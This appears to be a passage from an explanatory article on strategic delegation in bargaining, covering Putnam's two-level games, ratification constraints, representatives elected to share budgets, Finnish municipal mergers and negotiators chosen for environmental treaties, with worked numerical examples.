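People outside parliament can also be ratifiers. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. By the same definition, a person who must approve a deal negotiated by an AI system is a ratifier.

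Putnam's opening case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. The United States wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, while other governments complained about America's appetite for imported oil. The German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of national output, and the Japanese prime minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. President Jimmy Carter pledged that by the end of 1980 he would remove the price controls that had kept American oil below world prices.

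Putnam argues that these governments would very probably not have made such changes without the summit, but that foreign pressure alone would not have been enough. In each country a faction already wanted the policy for domestic reasons but lacked the strength to get it through. Schmidt's own office favoured a stimulus, while the Finance Ministry, his coalition partners and the bankers opposed it. He acted reluctant in public and let other countries push him into a policy he privately wanted. American officials sometimes invited foreign negotiators to press them harder on oil imports.

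The summit also made new trades possible. An American who opposed higher oil prices might accept them in return for more jobs in export industries. Congress could not offer him that bargain because the jobs depended on faster growth abroad, but Carter could obtain it from Germany and Japan. Divisions at home therefore helped the governments reach a deal at Bonn. Schmidt's behaviour is also a warning for research on tied hands, because a leader who says he is under pressure may welcome that pressure.

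### How a smaller win-set changes the deal

A side's win-set is the set of deals its ratifier would accept. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing 100 units. A's parliament will reject any share below 40, and B's will reject any share below 30. A's share can therefore be anything from 40 to 70, and the midpoint is 55.

If A's parliament instead insists on at least 55, A's share must lie between 55 and 70, and the midpoint rises to 62.5. If it insists on more than 70, no deal is possible. A smaller win-set thus helps a state only if it still overlaps with the other side's.

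The midpoint is one possible prediction. The Nash bargaining solution gives another, which depends on who objects to a low share. If A's delegate would himself rather have no deal than take less than 55, and B's delegate would himself rather have no deal than take less than 30, the solution maximises (x − 55) × (70 − x), where x is A's share. This gives A 62.5, the same as the midpoint.

Now suppose both negotiators are moderates who would gain from any share above zero, and only their parliaments object. From the deals that both parliaments would accept, they choose the one that maximises x × (100 − x). The table compares this rule with the midpoint.

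| A's parliament needs | B's parliament needs | Possible shares for A | Midpoint | Nash solution with moderate negotiators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 40 to 70 | 55 | 50 |
| 55 | 30 | 55 to 70 | 62.5 | 55 |
| 55 | 45 | 55 only | 55 | 55 |
| 75 | 30 | none | no deal | no deal |

Moderate negotiators who would split 100 units evenly still do so when A's parliament requires only 40 for A. When it requires 55, they give A exactly 55, because under this rule a veto moves the deal just far enough to win approval. A delegate with the same minimum would get 62.5, so a ratification requirement may help A less than a tough delegate would.

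### What determines the size of a win-set

A ratifier compares the proposed deal with no deal, so it will accept fewer deals if it can live comfortably without one. Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and to drive harder bargains in those they make.

A two-thirds requirement for ratification almost always leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set, because the leader can count on his party's votes. Putnam saw this in 1986, when House and Senate members met to settle a tax bill. The chairman of the House delegation had firmer control of his members than his Senate counterpart did, and the final bill was closer to the Senate's version. For the same reason, a dictator's diplomats can't plausibly say that public opinion prevents them from conceding.

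Divisions at home can either enlarge or shrink the win-set. In the Panama talks, few Americans thought the treaty gave their own country too much. They disagreed mainly about how far to risk a breakdown to get more, and the hardliners made ratification less certain. Division can give a negotiator more room when people want different things. Suppose 45% of voters would accept only deal X, another 45% only deal Y, and 10% either. Both deals would then win 55% of the vote. If instead 90% would accept only X and 10% would accept either, Y would fail.

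Negotiators can also change their own win-sets. Carter's staff offered public works projects to win wavering senators' votes for the canal treaty. A popular leader can get more deals ratified, which makes agreement easier but makes him less convincing when he says he can't concede more. Putnam remarks that a country might get better terms by sending a clerk, and that diplomats have good reason to refuse to deal with someone of lower rank. A leader who stirs up his public to look firm abroad may later find that it won't accept a compromise.

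### When ratification fails

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise it could have kept, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot keep its promise because ratification fails. After the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, Congress refused to abolish a method of valuing imports that American negotiators had agreed to give up.

At Bonn, negotiators worried more about whether the others could keep their promises than about the temptation to cheat, which had been the focus of research on cooperation between states. Carter acted on oil prices as agreed, even though Germany and Japan had carried out their promises more than six months earlier and he could have kept the benefits without doing his part.

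A negotiator gains most if the other side believes his country will ratify the proposed deal but reject a slightly worse one. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn to help make this case. Carter persuaded Schmidt that freeing oil prices immediately was politically impossible but that he could do it by 1981. Such claims are hard to check, and Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other countries.

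If everyone knows what the ratifier will accept, nobody has reason to sign a deal it will reject. In *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, Iida (1993) turned Putnam's account into a formal model and found that ratification can fail when information about domestic politics is incomplete. Even then, the constrained negotiator may do better on average than he would without the constraint.

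A variation on the example shows how both can be true. Suppose B makes one final offer, and each negotiator gets 30 if there is no deal. If A's negotiator needed nobody's approval, B would offer 30. Now suppose A's parliament must approve the deal, and the least it will accept is either 55 or 65, with equal probability. An offer of 65 would certainly pass and leave B with 35. An offer of 55 would leave B with 45 if it passed and 30 if it failed, or 37.5 on average. B therefore offers 55, which the parliament rejects half the time. A's negotiator still gets 42.5 on average, compared with 30 if no approval were needed.

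Iida (1996) adds that governments can't easily solve the problem by polling their ratifiers first. Ratifiers who expect a poll to affect the negotiations have a reason to demand more than they would settle for, so polling can tighten the constraint.

### When a constraint at home helps

The claim that a negotiator gains from a ratifier who is hard to satisfy became known as the Schelling conjecture. Its critics mostly accept that a veto can block bad deals, but point out that it can also block good ones.

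Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, found that the conjecture holds only if the legislature is not too hawkish, which in trade policy means too protectionist. Suppose a president wants a tariff of 4%, a foreign government wants 0%, and without a legislature they would agree on 2%. If the legislature rejects anything below 4%, the president gets the tariff he wants. If it rejects anything below 7%, he gets 7%, which is further from what he wants than 2% was. In the division of 100 units, A always preferred a larger share, so the parliament could hurt the negotiator only by preventing a deal, whereas a president who wants a moderate tariff can be worse off even when the deal goes through.

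Milner and Rosendorff's results are less favourable to the conjecture when an election leaves the executive unsure what the legislature will want. Greater division between executive and legislature then makes ratification more likely to fail and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign government. These predictions depend partly on how they modelled the bargaining. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objects that the Nash solution, as they applied it, leaves out compromise that real negotiators should be expected to make. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which elections can also work against hawkish negotiators, who sometimes reject deals that would benefit both sides and in extreme cases accept worse deals than doves do.

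Most early models put a ratifier on only one side. Tarar (2001) put a ratifier on both sides in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*. If one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the more constrained negotiator does better than if neither had a constraint, and the other does worse. But the opposite can happen if information is incomplete. The advantage can also cancel out, as it did with two tough delegates. In the third row of the table, the midpoint returns to 55 because B's parliament demands 45.

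In these arguments, the ratifier has power because it would rather have no deal than a bad one. Humphreys (2007), in *Strategic Ratification*, asked what happens when any deal would be better for the ratifier than none. Earlier models mostly implied that it would then approve whatever the negotiators signed. Humphreys pointed out that a rejection often reopens the talks, so a ratifier can turn down an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. Putnam had suggested in a note that this possibility might explain Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's opposition to the Versailles Treaty in 1919, but he left it out of his analysis.

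Suppose two negotiators take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, and each round of delay makes it worth 10% less to them. With no ratifier, the first to propose offers the other about 47 cents. Now suppose any deal needs the approval of a ratifier who will receive 1% of the second negotiator's share, and each round of delay makes the money worth only 1% less to her. Because she loses so little by waiting, she rejects low offers. Humphreys's formula then gives the second negotiator's side about 91 cents. If the ratifier received nothing, or were no more patient than the second negotiator, her veto would change nothing.

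This result holds only if the ratifier can send the negotiators back repeatedly. A parliament that gets only one vote on a treaty does not have the same power.

Humphreys found broad support for the conjecture when delay hurts everyone, with exceptions when the negotiators are very impatient and there is little to divide. In one example, the negotiators disagree on one issue and agree on a second, but the ratifier disagrees with them both on the second. One negotiator wins her approval by giving way mainly on the second issue, which matters little to him but a great deal to his counterpart. Both negotiators end up worse off than without her. A ratifier therefore helps her negotiator most when she is more extreme than he is on the issue in dispute but shares his views on the rest.

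### Evidence from European negotiations

The European Union (EU) is well suited to testing the conjecture because its governments negotiate treaties together but ratify them under different national rules. It also negotiates trade agreements as a bloc. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000) attribute the EU's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the bargaining power its unusual institutions give its negotiators.

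König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, examined the negotiations for the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. For each country, they identified the party whose votes would decide ratification and estimated its views from a survey of its voters. They counted a domestic constraint in each area where that party opposed closer integration. In earlier work on the same treaty, Simon Hug and Thomas König had found that governments with constraints in more areas gained more.

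König and Slapin then compared the treaty with the predictions of several models. In some, either the European Parliament or the Dutch government, which chaired the talks, proposed a deal that every member state preferred to the existing rules. In others, one of these two bargained with a single member state, which had more power the more constraints it faced at home. On substantive issues such as the environment and workers' rights, the most accurate model had the European Parliament bargaining with Finland, the most constrained state. Its prediction was 0.70 away from the actual treaty on their scale, compared with 1.24 and 1.43 for the models without domestic constraints.

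The constraints did not improve the predictions on institutions and procedures. The best model with the constraints missed by 1.09, while the models without them missed by 1.03 and 1.01.

Even the better result supports the conjecture only modestly. König and Slapin assumed that constraints make a government more patient and therefore more powerful, and tested whether this assumption led to accurate predictions. Every government also had to agree to the treaty, so a reluctant one could have held back the others even if its parliament did not constrain it. A prediction based on bargaining between the European Parliament and Britain, the state least keen on integration, missed by 0.76, making it almost as good as the one with Finland.

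They also looked at governments that favoured integration but needed votes from a party that did not. On matters of substance, Austria and Denmark, whose governments were only moderately keen on integration, got results close to what they wanted. The keener governments of France, Italy and the Netherlands ended up relatively far from their goals, despite facing similar opposition at home. Sweden's government was also keen, but it got close to what it wanted. The pattern fits Milner and Rosendorff's argument that a constraint stops helping when the ratifier's views are too far from the negotiator's. But a government with moderate aims may end up close to a compromise because it wanted something similar from the start.

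Denmark came closest to its goals on both kinds of issue. König and Slapin suggest another possible reason, which their method could not measure. The other governments at Amsterdam knew that Danish ratification required a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum, and that Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty, Maastricht, in 1992.

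## Electing representatives to win a larger share of a common budget

In talks over a price or a treaty, a delegate serves his principal well by wanting a deal less than she does. But when several districts share a budget, voters may gain by electing a representative who wants public spending more than they do. Suppose two towns share a council and one of them gets a new library. That town's residents enjoy the whole benefit, but taxpayers in both towns pay for it. The residents therefore want a bigger library than they would if they had to pay for it alone.

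### Two districts with one budget

Suppose the median voter in each district has a taste of m for local spending. If her district gets g, she values it at m ln g, so each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. She pays half of all spending in tax. In district 1 her well-being is

m ln g₁ − (g₁ + g₂) / 2

Each district elects one representative, and the legislature chooses the spending that maximises the sum of the two representatives' well-being. Because this sum includes both halves of the tax, it includes the full cost of every dollar spent. The legislature therefore spends on each district until the last dollar is worth one dollar to that district's representative. With this formula, a district's spending equals its representative's taste.

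If both districts elect people like their median voters, each district gets spending of m, the efficient level, which maximises the two median voters' combined well-being. But the median voter in district 1 pays only 50 cents of each dollar spent there, so she wants spending to rise to 2m, where the last dollar is worth 50 cents to her. A representative who shares her taste will get her only m, so she elects someone with a taste of 2m.

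The table shows what happens when m is 10.

| Taste of representative 1 | Taste of representative 2 | Tax in each district | Well-being of median voter 1 | Well-being of median voter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Each median voter is better off electing the keen spender, whatever the other district does. When both do so, spending is double the efficient level and both are worse off than if they had elected people like themselves. With N districts, each voter pays only 1/N of the cost of local projects, so she elects someone whose taste for spending is N times her own taste, m, and spending is N times the efficient level. If each district paid for its own projects, she would elect someone who shares her taste.

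Like the case for tough delegates, the example assumes that legislators know what their colleagues want.

### When to share a budget at all

The example also assumes that the legislature gives both representatives equal weight. *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (Besley and Coate 1999, final version 2003) compares this cooperative legislature with a non-cooperative one, in which one district's representative gains power at random and chooses all the spending to suit himself. The non-cooperative case represents a legislature in which the smallest possible majority takes what it can.

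When legislators don't cooperate, voters have no reason to elect anyone unlike themselves. If their representative is in power, they want him to choose what they would choose, and if he is not, his tastes make no difference. But the losing district pays half the taxes and may get nothing. When legislators cooperate, both districts get services, but cooperation gives voters an incentive to elect representatives who favor more spending than they do, and total spending is too high.

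The strength of this incentive depends on spillovers, the benefits that people in one district get from spending in the other. Spillovers are small for a park that mainly serves its own neighbourhood and large for cleaner air, which helps everyone. The table applies Besley and Coate's formulas to two identical districts in which the efficient level of public spending is 20% of income.

| Weight a citizen puts on the other district's services | Spending if each district decides and pays for itself | Spending by a cooperative legislature with shared taxes |
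|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 33% |
| one quarter | 16% | 24% |
| one half | 11% | 20% |

Without spillovers, districts that govern themselves choose the efficient level of spending, and a shared legislature overspends. It spends less than double the efficient amount because in this model a tax hurts more as it takes a larger share of income. As spillovers grow, self-governing districts spend too little, since each ignores the benefit to its neighbour. The shared legislature does better, because a representative who is keen on services now increases spending in both districts, and his voters can no longer gain much at their neighbours' expense. When citizens put a quarter of the weight on the other district's services, the shared legislature is only slightly better than self-government.

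Besley and Coate contrast this with Wallace Oates's 1972 argument, which assumed that a central government would provide the same services everywhere and choose the best common level. Under that assumption, central government is never worse than local government for identical districts, and it is better whenever there are spillovers. Once voters choose the central legislators, however, it can be worse even for identical districts. The extra spending of a shared legislature can still be an improvement if the average citizen values public services much more than the median voter does, because self-governing districts then spend too little.

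When districts want different levels of spending, strategic voters may elect representatives who want to spend less than they do, as well as representatives who want to spend more. Suppose one district's median voter would spend 10% of income and the other's would spend 20%, and everyone cares equally about services in both districts. A cooperative legislature would average the two representatives' preferences. In equilibrium, the low-spending district elects someone who sees no value in public services, and the other elects someone who would spend 40%. The legislature then spends 20%, which is what the high-spending district's median voter wanted.

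### A president to restrain the legislature

In the example where m is 10, a voter gains 2 units of well-being by electing a keen spender but loses 5 when the other district elects one. She would like someone to restrain only the other district's representative. Nobody can do that, but a president elected by both districts could restrain both representatives. A president who vetoed any total budget above 20 could restore the outcome in the first row of the table, which both median voters prefer to the outcome in the last.

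*The Economics of Split-Ticket Voting in Representative Democracies* (Chari, Jones and Marimon, 1997) uses a model to explain why Americans often vote for one party for president and another for Congress. In the model, everyone pays the same tax, but the benefits of spending go to particular districts. A voter can therefore want a legislator who brings money to her district and a president who limits total spending. She can also be satisfied with her own representative but dissatisfied with Congress as a whole, as Americans often say they are.

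Voters cannot always hold spending down this way. In the model, total spending with a president is too high only if the president's powers are limited. It is also too high in a parliamentary system, where voters do not choose the head of government separately. Chari and colleagues add that their model can support an argument for term limits.

Split tickets alone are weak evidence for this theory. A voter may split her ticket because she likes one candidate personally, or because she wants each party to moderate the other's policies. The theory also requires her to prefer a representative who values spending more than she does, and a count of split tickets doesn't measure that preference.

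### Bargaining power against a place in the majority

Voters in Chari and colleagues' model have another reason to elect representatives who strongly favor spending. A legislator building a majority looks for colleagues who will ask for little in return for their votes, so those who already want the spending badly are more likely to be included. In Harstad's model, voters must weigh this better chance of joining the majority against the better terms that a tough delegate gets, and which matters more depends largely on the voting rule.

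In a simplified version, five districts consider a joint project worth 10 to each of them after its cost. Their representatives can agree on payments between districts. The representatives whose votes are needed form a coalition, which can tax each district outside it 10. They share the gains equally, counting the project at the value each of them personally places on it. The table shows how one district fares with three kinds of representative when the other four districts send representatives who value the project at 10.

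| Value of the project to the district's delegate | District's gain if all five must agree | District's gain if three of five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 on average |
| 12 | 8.4 | 15.3 |

Under unanimity, the delegate who values the project at 5 does best for his district. The five representatives together value the project at 45, so each must get 9. The project gives him only 5, so the others pay his district 4. Its voters value the project at 10, so they end up with 14.

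If only three of the five members must agree, the others don't need this delegate and leave him out, so his district pays a tax of 10 for a project worth 10. The eager delegate now does best because he is certain to be one of the three. A member who valued the project at 10 would bring his district 16.7 if he were included, a little more than the eager delegate does, but if all five members were like him, he would have only a three-in-five chance of being included.

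The same reasoning applies to every district, so the voting rule affects which projects go ahead. If approval must be unanimous, all the districts send reluctant delegates, who reject some projects their voters would have wanted. If a small majority is enough, they may all send eager delegates, who approve projects that cost more than they are worth. A small majority also has less reason to care what a project costs the districts outside it.

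The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that public spending should need unanimous consent, because otherwise the majority would exploit the minority. Harstad finds that Wicksell would be right if the districts' voters made the decision themselves, but that the best rule requires less than unanimity when they act through delegates. Under that rule, voters still choose delegates somewhat more reluctant than themselves, which offsets the majority's tendency to approve too much.

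Eager delegates become more attractive when the majority can take more from the minority, since those left out then lose more. They become less attractive when the same coalition stays together from one issue to the next, because eagerness then does little to win a place in it. Sending someone with unusual tastes has a further drawback if the delegate also governs at home, as a national minister does. A minister chosen for his hostility to joint projects may also turn down good ones in his own country.

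Harstad suggests that the theory fits a common view of the European Union. The Council usually needs unanimity or a large majority, and it has a reputation for blocking changes that the Commission and the Parliament would accept by simple majority. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three bodies differ in more than their voting rules. National ministers sit in the Council and may resist European projects to protect their own powers. Voters also do not choose the Commission the way the model's districts choose their delegates.

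Harstad cites a 2005 model by Robert Dur and Hein Roelfsema in which the kind of delegate voters choose also depends on how districts share costs.

### Public goods, local projects and fear of extreme policies

Legislators often divide a budget between a public good, which benefits every district, and local projects ("pork" in American usage), which each benefit only one. A representative who wants more spending may want it on either. Volden and Wiseman (2007), in *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods*, found that a strong desire for the public good can reduce the amount provided. The legislator who proposes the budget needs other legislators' votes. If they badly want the public good, a small amount of it may be enough to win them over, leaving the proposer more money for his own district.

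*Strategic delegation in a legislative bargaining model with pork and public goods* (Christiansen, 2013) adds voters to this model. When their taste for pork is not too strong, voters who choose strategically elect representatives who will direct more money to the public good. The legislature then generally has at least as many members who favour the public good as there are districts that do. When voters choose strategically, a larger legislature spends a greater share of its budget on the public good.

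This differs from the two-district example, where adding districts made the waste worse. In that example, each extra dollar for a library came partly from other districts' taxpayers, but here the budget is fixed, so legislators can only change how they divide it. Whether voters want a representative who is keen to spend therefore depends partly on whether the legislature can raise more money.

A laboratory experiment gave the underlying bargaining theory mixed support. *Greasing the Wheels* (Christiansen 2015) tested the prediction that players who care more about pork can end up contributing more to the public good. Individual players held out for larger contributions, as predicted, but average contributions did not change. The prediction is about how legislators bargain, so even a clear result would not have shown how voters choose them.

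In Klumpp's model, voters who choose representatives less keen on change than themselves do so to insure against extreme proposals. In one of his examples, the median voters of five districts want policy to move by −2, −1, 4.2, 9 and 10 units from where it is now. These could be cuts and increases in a national budget. A legislator drawn at random makes one proposal, which needs three votes to pass.

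The median voter in the middle district wants a change of 4.2, but she does best to elect someone who wants only 2.1. He will vote for nothing above 4.2, so the representatives who want 9 and 10 have to propose 4.2. If she elected someone who shared her views, he would accept anything up to 8.4, and those two representatives would propose 8.4. The drawback of her choice is that her representative will propose 2.1 when his own turn comes.

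As a result, the average policy is a change of 2.1. Klumpp compares this with five districts that want changes of −3, −2, 4, 4.4 and 4.5, which elect their median voters and get an average policy of 2.58. Every district in the original example wants a higher figure than its counterpart in the second, but the average policy is lower because the wider disagreement makes the middle district more cautious.

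Klumpp derives two thresholds for when districts elect representatives who want less change than their median voters. Both apply when the middle district wants an increase. If the district that wants the largest increase wants more than twice as much as the middle one, at least one district always elects such a representative. If it wants less than 1 + 1/N times as much, where N is the number of districts, all districts elect their median voters. Between the two thresholds, either can happen. With 101 districts, the lower threshold is only about 1% above the increase the middle district wants, so small differences between districts may be enough to produce this caution.

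The insurance would lose its value if members lost little by making new proposals after one failed. The outcome would then approach what the median legislator wants, no matter who proposed first, so voters would have no extreme proposals to insure against.

### Evidence from Finnish mergers

A merger of two municipalities puts their residents under one council with one budget. Finland had 47 mergers involving 130 municipalities between its 2004 and 2008 local elections. *Local Representation and Strategic Voting* (Saarimaa and Tukiainen, 2015) used these mergers to study whether people vote for candidates from their own area.

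Finnish elections suit the question because each voter chooses one candidate, and a party's seats go to its candidates with the most votes. Polling districts mostly stayed the same after the mergers, so Saarimaa and Tukiainen could see how residents of each old municipality voted. They also recalculated the 2004 results as if the municipalities had already merged. In that recalculation, among the one-third of merged municipalities with the most to lose, which averaged about 2,500 residents, local candidates would have won less than 2% of the new council's seats.

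Voters in such places concentrated their votes on fewer candidates. In a municipality that expected to win no seats, the merger raised the most popular candidate's share of the vote by about 9 percentage points on average. In the third of municipalities with the most to lose, this share had averaged about 7% before the mergers. Votes did not become more concentrated in municipalities that expected to keep most of the seats. The tactic seems to have worked. Of the 120 merged municipalities in the data, 20 would have had no councillor based on their 2004 votes, but they won almost three each on average, and only one won none.

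The response was stronger where residents had more to lose from distant services. Each additional 10 kilometres between voters and the new municipal centre added about 5 points to the leading candidate's share. In one merger of ten municipalities, the leading candidate's share barely changed in the largest. It rose by 8 and 9 points in two small municipalities where residents were 15 and 18 kilometres farther from the new centre than from their old one, and by 29 points in a third small municipality where they were about 30 kilometres farther.

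Some of this could have happened without strategic voting. After merging, small municipalities had fewer and better-educated local candidates, so votes might have gathered behind them anyway. But the concentration of votes was closely related to distance, and these changes in the candidates were not. Votes also became more concentrated among candidates who had stood in both elections. The municipalities chose to merge, which could bias the comparison, but in earlier elections their voting patterns had followed the same trend as those of other municipalities. Saarimaa and Tukiainen could not observe how hard each candidate campaigned.

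The study is good evidence that voters want their own representative on a body that controls a shared budget, and that they will switch candidates to get one. It is only an indirect test of the theory that voters elect people keener on spending than themselves, because the data show where candidates lived but not how much they wanted to spend. Saarimaa and Tukiainen suggest that a local candidate appeals to voters partly because he is likely to share their preferences, which is the ordinary reason for choosing a representative. They also found that voters did not respond more strongly where the merging municipalities had previously differed more in tax rates or spending.

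A direct test would compare how much voters and their councillors wanted to spend before and after a merger. If the two-district model is right, councillors should become keener on local spending than their voters are. The gap should be widest in the smallest municipalities, whose residents pay the smallest share of the cost of local projects.

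## Electing less green negotiators for environmental treaties

Voters in a district that shares a budget want more local projects because the district pays only part of their cost. A country that cuts its carbon emissions, by contrast, pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Its voters may care about the climate and still gain by electing a negotiator who cares less than they do. Because he minds less if there is no treaty, the other country has to make larger cuts or pay his country to sign.

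Economists call a reduction in pollution abatement. They often call politicians green or brown, depending on how much they care about the environment.

### Two countries and one treaty

Suppose two countries emit a gas that does the same harm wherever it comes from. The median voter in each country values every unit of abatement at 10, whichever country carries it out. A country that abates q units pays q²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before.

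Without a treaty, each country abates 10 units, because any more would cost more than the 10 per unit it is worth at home. Each median voter then gets 10 × 20 = 200 from the total abatement and pays 50, which leaves her with 150. If the two median voters negotiated in person, they would count the benefit to both countries, which is 20 per unit, so each country would abate 20 units. Each voter would then get 10 × 40 = 400 and pay 200, which would leave her with 200.

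Now suppose each country elects a delegate, and the delegates value a unit of abatement at b₁ and b₂. They can include side payments in the treaty, so they agree on the abatement that is best for the two of them together and then divide the gain. A unit is worth b₁ + b₂ to them jointly, so each country abates b₁ + b₂ units. If the talks fail, country 1 abates b₁ and country 2 abates b₂. The Nash bargaining solution gives both delegates the same gain over that outcome, which means that country 2 pays country 1

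¾(b₂² − b₁²)

The money therefore goes to the country with the less green delegate. Country 1's median voter still values abatement at 10, so in total she gets

20(b₁ + b₂) − (b₁ + b₂)²/2 + ¾(b₂² − b₁²)

As b₁ rises, this changes at a rate of 20 − (b₁ + b₂) − 1.5b₁, and she does best where the rate is zero. If the other country's voter reasons the same way, both delegates have the same value b. Then 20 = 3.5b, so each voter chooses a delegate who values abatement at about 5.7.

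| Arrangement | Delegates' values | Abatement per country | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | 10 | 150 | 150 |
| Median voters bargain in person | 10 and 10 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Only country 1 chooses strategically | 4 and 10 | 14 | 245 | 119 |
| Both choose strategically | 5.7 and 5.7 | 11.4 | 163 | 163 |
| Both choose strategically, but voters decide if talks fail | 7.5 and 7.5 | 15 | 187.5 | 187.5 |

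In the third row, country 2 pays 63 to country 1, and country 2's voters end up worse off than without a treaty. They can protect themselves by electing someone less green too. Once both countries have done so, neither pays the other, and the treaty is worth only 13 to each voter instead of 50.

In the last row, the voters themselves set their country's abatement if talks fail. This does less damage, as in Segendorff's model. But the fourth row is more realistic, because an elected government normally decides both what to sign and what to do without a treaty.

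### When bargaining is worse than no bargaining

The treaty in the example still helps a little, but Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, found that voters can be better off if their governments cannot negotiate at all. Voters who know there will be no talks may elect greener politicians, and there may be less environmental damage. In their model, when pollution is fully global, the politicians who negotiate pay no attention to the environment, and the treaty achieves nothing.

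That extreme result depends on the cost of abatement. *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets* (Arvaniti and Habla, 2021) assumes, as in the example, that each unit of abatement costs more than the last. Identical countries can then elect delegates who still care somewhat about pollution.

A treaty can also achieve nothing when the delegates do care. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, uses the same formulas as the example, but his delegates differ in how costly they find abatement rather than in how much they value it. With the numbers above, each electorate picks someone who would abate nothing on his own. In the talks he takes account of the other country's benefit and agrees to 10 units, the amount his voters would have abated without a treaty. Their payoff is back at 150. Choosing him spares his voters the extra abatement that a treaty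 would otherwise demand, but it has no effect on how much the other country abates. Harstad notes that delegation exactly cancels cooperation only in this particular model.

A treaty can harm one of the countries when they differ. In the next table, country 1's value stays at 10 while country 2's falls, and both electorates choose their delegates strategically.

| Country 2's value per unit | Country 1 without a treaty | Country 1 with a treaty | Country 2 without a treaty | Country 2 with a treaty |
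|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 163 | 150 | 163 |
| 5 | 100 | 92 | 63 | 92 |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 11 | 32 |

In the middle row, country 2 elects someone who values abatement at about 1, and country 1 has to pay it 43. Total abatement rises from 15 to about 17 units, but country 1's voters would prefer no treaty. In the bottom row, both countries gain again. Country 2 would abate only one unit anyway, so it gains little leverage by electing a delegate who would abate nothing.

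Arvaniti and Habla find the same pattern for countries with equal abatement costs. In their model, a treaty always lowers total emissions, but both countries benefit only if they value the environment very similarly or very differently. They calculate that a joint carbon market between any two of China, the EU and the United States would not benefit both. The three suffer similar damage from emissions, but their abatement costs differ too much. An agreement that capped each country's emissions without letting them trade permits would do better, because voters choose less green delegates when their country could win a payment.

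Economists disagree about how much differences between countries matter. Arvaniti and Habla report a 2017 model by Loeper in which the benefit of cooperation depends only on the shape of the demand for the public good, not on the countries' size or their voters' preferences. They attribute the disagreement to how costs are modeled. If each unit costs the same to provide, the more efficient country should provide everything and the other should pay it. For the climate, they argue, it is hardly ever best for one country to make all the emission cuts.

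### When governments do not negotiate

In the main example, voters have no reason to elect anyone unlike themselves if there will be no talks. A unit of abatement is always worth 10, so country 2 abates 10 units whatever country 1 does. Voters do have a reason, even without talks, if each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last. Country 2 then abates more when country 1 abates less, which makes abatement a strategic substitute, like sewage treatment in the two towns on a lake.

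Suppose Q units of total abatement are now worth 30Q − Q²/2 to each country's median voter, with the same costs as before. If both governments share their voters' views, each abates 10 and each voter gets a net benefit of 350. If country 1 elects a politician who cares half as much about pollution, it abates 6, and country 2 responds by abating 12. Country 1's voter then gets 360 and country 2's gets 306. If both elect such politicians, each country abates 7.5 and each voter gets about 309. Habla and Winkler (2015) call this a prisoner's dilemma in *Strategic Delegation and Non-cooperative International Permit Markets*.

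In *International externalities, strategic interaction, and domestic politics*, Siqueira (2003) had found a similar problem with environmental taxes. If each country sets its own tax on a polluting good, voters can end up worse off by leaving the choice to elected politicians. He reached a different conclusion for pollution that crosses the border in only one direction. That makes sense, since upstream voters don't suffer from their neighbour's pollution and downstream voters can do little to influence the country that pollutes them.

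### When voters want someone greener

Voters can have the opposite incentive when countries compete for business. *Strategic Delegation of Environmental Policy Making* (Roelfsema 2004; shorter version 2007) models two identical countries with one firm each. The firms sell the same good to a third market, and production pollutes only the country where it takes place. Each government can tax or subsidise its firm's output.

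A tax at home lets the foreign firm expand, which pollutes the foreign country. If the foreign government cares enough about its environment, it raises its own tax. The home firm then loses less business, so a voter can get cleaner air for less lost income by electing someone greener than herself. In Roelfsema's model, voters put a weight λ on pollution relative to income, and they elect someone greener than themselves when λ is above ½. Below ½, governments prefer to subsidise their firms, and voters elect someone less green to commit to a larger subsidy.

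For example, voters with a weight of 1 elect politicians with a weight of about 1.12. On a scale where nobody would pay more than 1 for the good, this raises the tax from 0.14 to 0.17. Two governments that shared their voters' views and set taxes together would choose 0.40. But voters who expect their governments to cooperate elect politicians who don't care about pollution at all, and the tax is just 0.25. These politicians set the tax only to raise the price that foreign buyers pay. A tax of 0.25 is still better than 0.17, but when voters have a weight above 4/3, cooperation produces lower taxes than acting alone.

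Whether voters gain from electing a less green or a greener politician depends on how the other country responds when their own country adopts a stricter policy. They gain from a less green politician if the other country relaxes its policy, and from a greener one if it also becomes stricter. Hattori (2010), *Strategic Voting for Noncooperative Environmental Policies in Open Economies*, established this rule for governments that set their policies separately and firms that compete on quantity or price and sell more or less similar products.

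Roelfsema's result holds only if pollution stays mostly in the country that produces it, as with river pollution or local smog. If one country's factories pollute everyone's air equally, a government gains much less by driving production abroad. *Strategic Delegation and International Permit Markets* (Habla and Winkler, 2017) points out that the case for greener politicians therefore does not hold for greenhouse gases, which do the same damage wherever they are emitted.

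Voters in unequal countries may also depart from their own preferences in opposite directions. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* considers two such countries that cannot pay each other. One elects a government greener than its median voter, and the other elects a less green one. The two countries still abate more pollution than they would without a treaty, but strategic voting makes the treaty unstable.

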